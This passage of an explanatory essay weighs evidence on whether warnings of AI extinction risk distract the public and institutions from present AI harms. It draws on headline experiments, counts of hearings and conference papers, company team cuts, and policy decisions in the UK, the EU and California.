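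The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. A smaller rise in the third could have been due to chance.

The results for impact are less clear. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after an adjustment for the large number of hypotheses. In the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. The reported P-value implies a 95 percent interval from a drop of roughly 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. The simple average of the two experiments is a drop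 of about 0.15 points. The data therefore count against a large distraction effect, but the paper's title overstates the evidence against a small one.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would kill far more people. Most people don't seem to rank AI risks by expected deaths, so a warning about extinction may not lead them to give other harms lower priority.

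Participants also saw only five headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show whether years of repeated warnings gradually reduce concern, or whether even the observed effects last until the next day. Participants could give every risk a high score, while a voter or donor may have to choose between risks. And because the experiments measured concern about immediate harms in general, they can't show how the warnings affect concern about harms to poor or Black people in particular.

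Longer exposure can change minds. After the Harvard event, 60 percent of attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and their survey was about existential risk, so it doesn't show whether the newcomers became less concerned about discrimination.

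Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well enough to take much of it from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more with harms closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. That could help people whose problems resemble the audience's own, but it offers less hope to a welfare claimant in another country.

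### Hearings, headlines and staff

People can worry about two things at once, but institutions have less room to add a new concern without dropping an old one. A parliamentary committee, for example, can't hold two hearings at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

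*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms hasn't fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. Growth makes a large diversion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI one year, eight of them about present harms, and 20 the next year, ten of them about present harms. The number of hearings on present harms has risen, but their share has fallen from 80 to 50 percent. If the committee would have held 13 hearings on present harms in the second year without the extinction warnings, the warnings displaced three. If it would have held only eight, the warnings added two.

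Conference papers have followed a similar pattern. The number of ethics papers has grown, but their share at the general conferences has slipped. Those conferences now accept nearly three times as many papers as they did in 2020, so a safety paper doesn't necessarily take an ethics paper's place.

News space is more limited, as the disasters that went uncovered during the Olympics showed. At least one editor, John Mecklin of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, openly puts existential risks first. He argued that otherwise there won't be a civilization left to deal with the rest, according to *Columbia Journalism Review*. The *Bulletin* began as a magazine about nuclear weapons, so its priorities are weak evidence of a general newspaper's. Researchers could adapt the Olympics method by checking whether stories about wrongful arrests or stopped benefits become rarer in weeks when a prominent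 extinction warning gets heavy coverage.

Companies have cut staff who worked on present harms. The Conversation reported around the time of an open letter in early 2023 that most major technology firms had reduced their responsible AI teams. But the timing suggests that the best-known extinction warnings didn't cause the cuts. Gebru left Google in 2020, and Elon Musk eliminated Chowdhury's team after buying Twitter in 2022, when he was dismissing much of the company's staff. Companies have also cut teams working on catastrophic risks. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up the group it had created to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Companies rarely publish how many people they assign to each kind of harm, so it is hard to tell whether cuts to one team have benefited another.

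The British institute's turn away from bias comes closer to showing that warnings of extinction displace attention to present harms. But fear of catastrophe helped create the institute, and without that fear Britain might have had no such body to test for either kind of harm. The removal of discrimination from the main list in the EU's code of practice is a weaker example, because the list could have included discrimination as a fifth risk without dropping any of the other four.

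A more direct comparison comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models in September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or fire workers. Legislators had passed both bills, so a lack of time does not explain the different outcomes. Newsom objected that the workers' bill was too broad and would burden businesses using harmless tools. On the day of the veto, he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to respond properly to users at risk of suicide.

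People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction can also be political allies. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to keep states from regulating AI for years. Civil rights groups, child safety campaigners and people worried about catastrophe had all opposed the measure because it threatened state laws on discrimination, deepfakes and the most powerful models.
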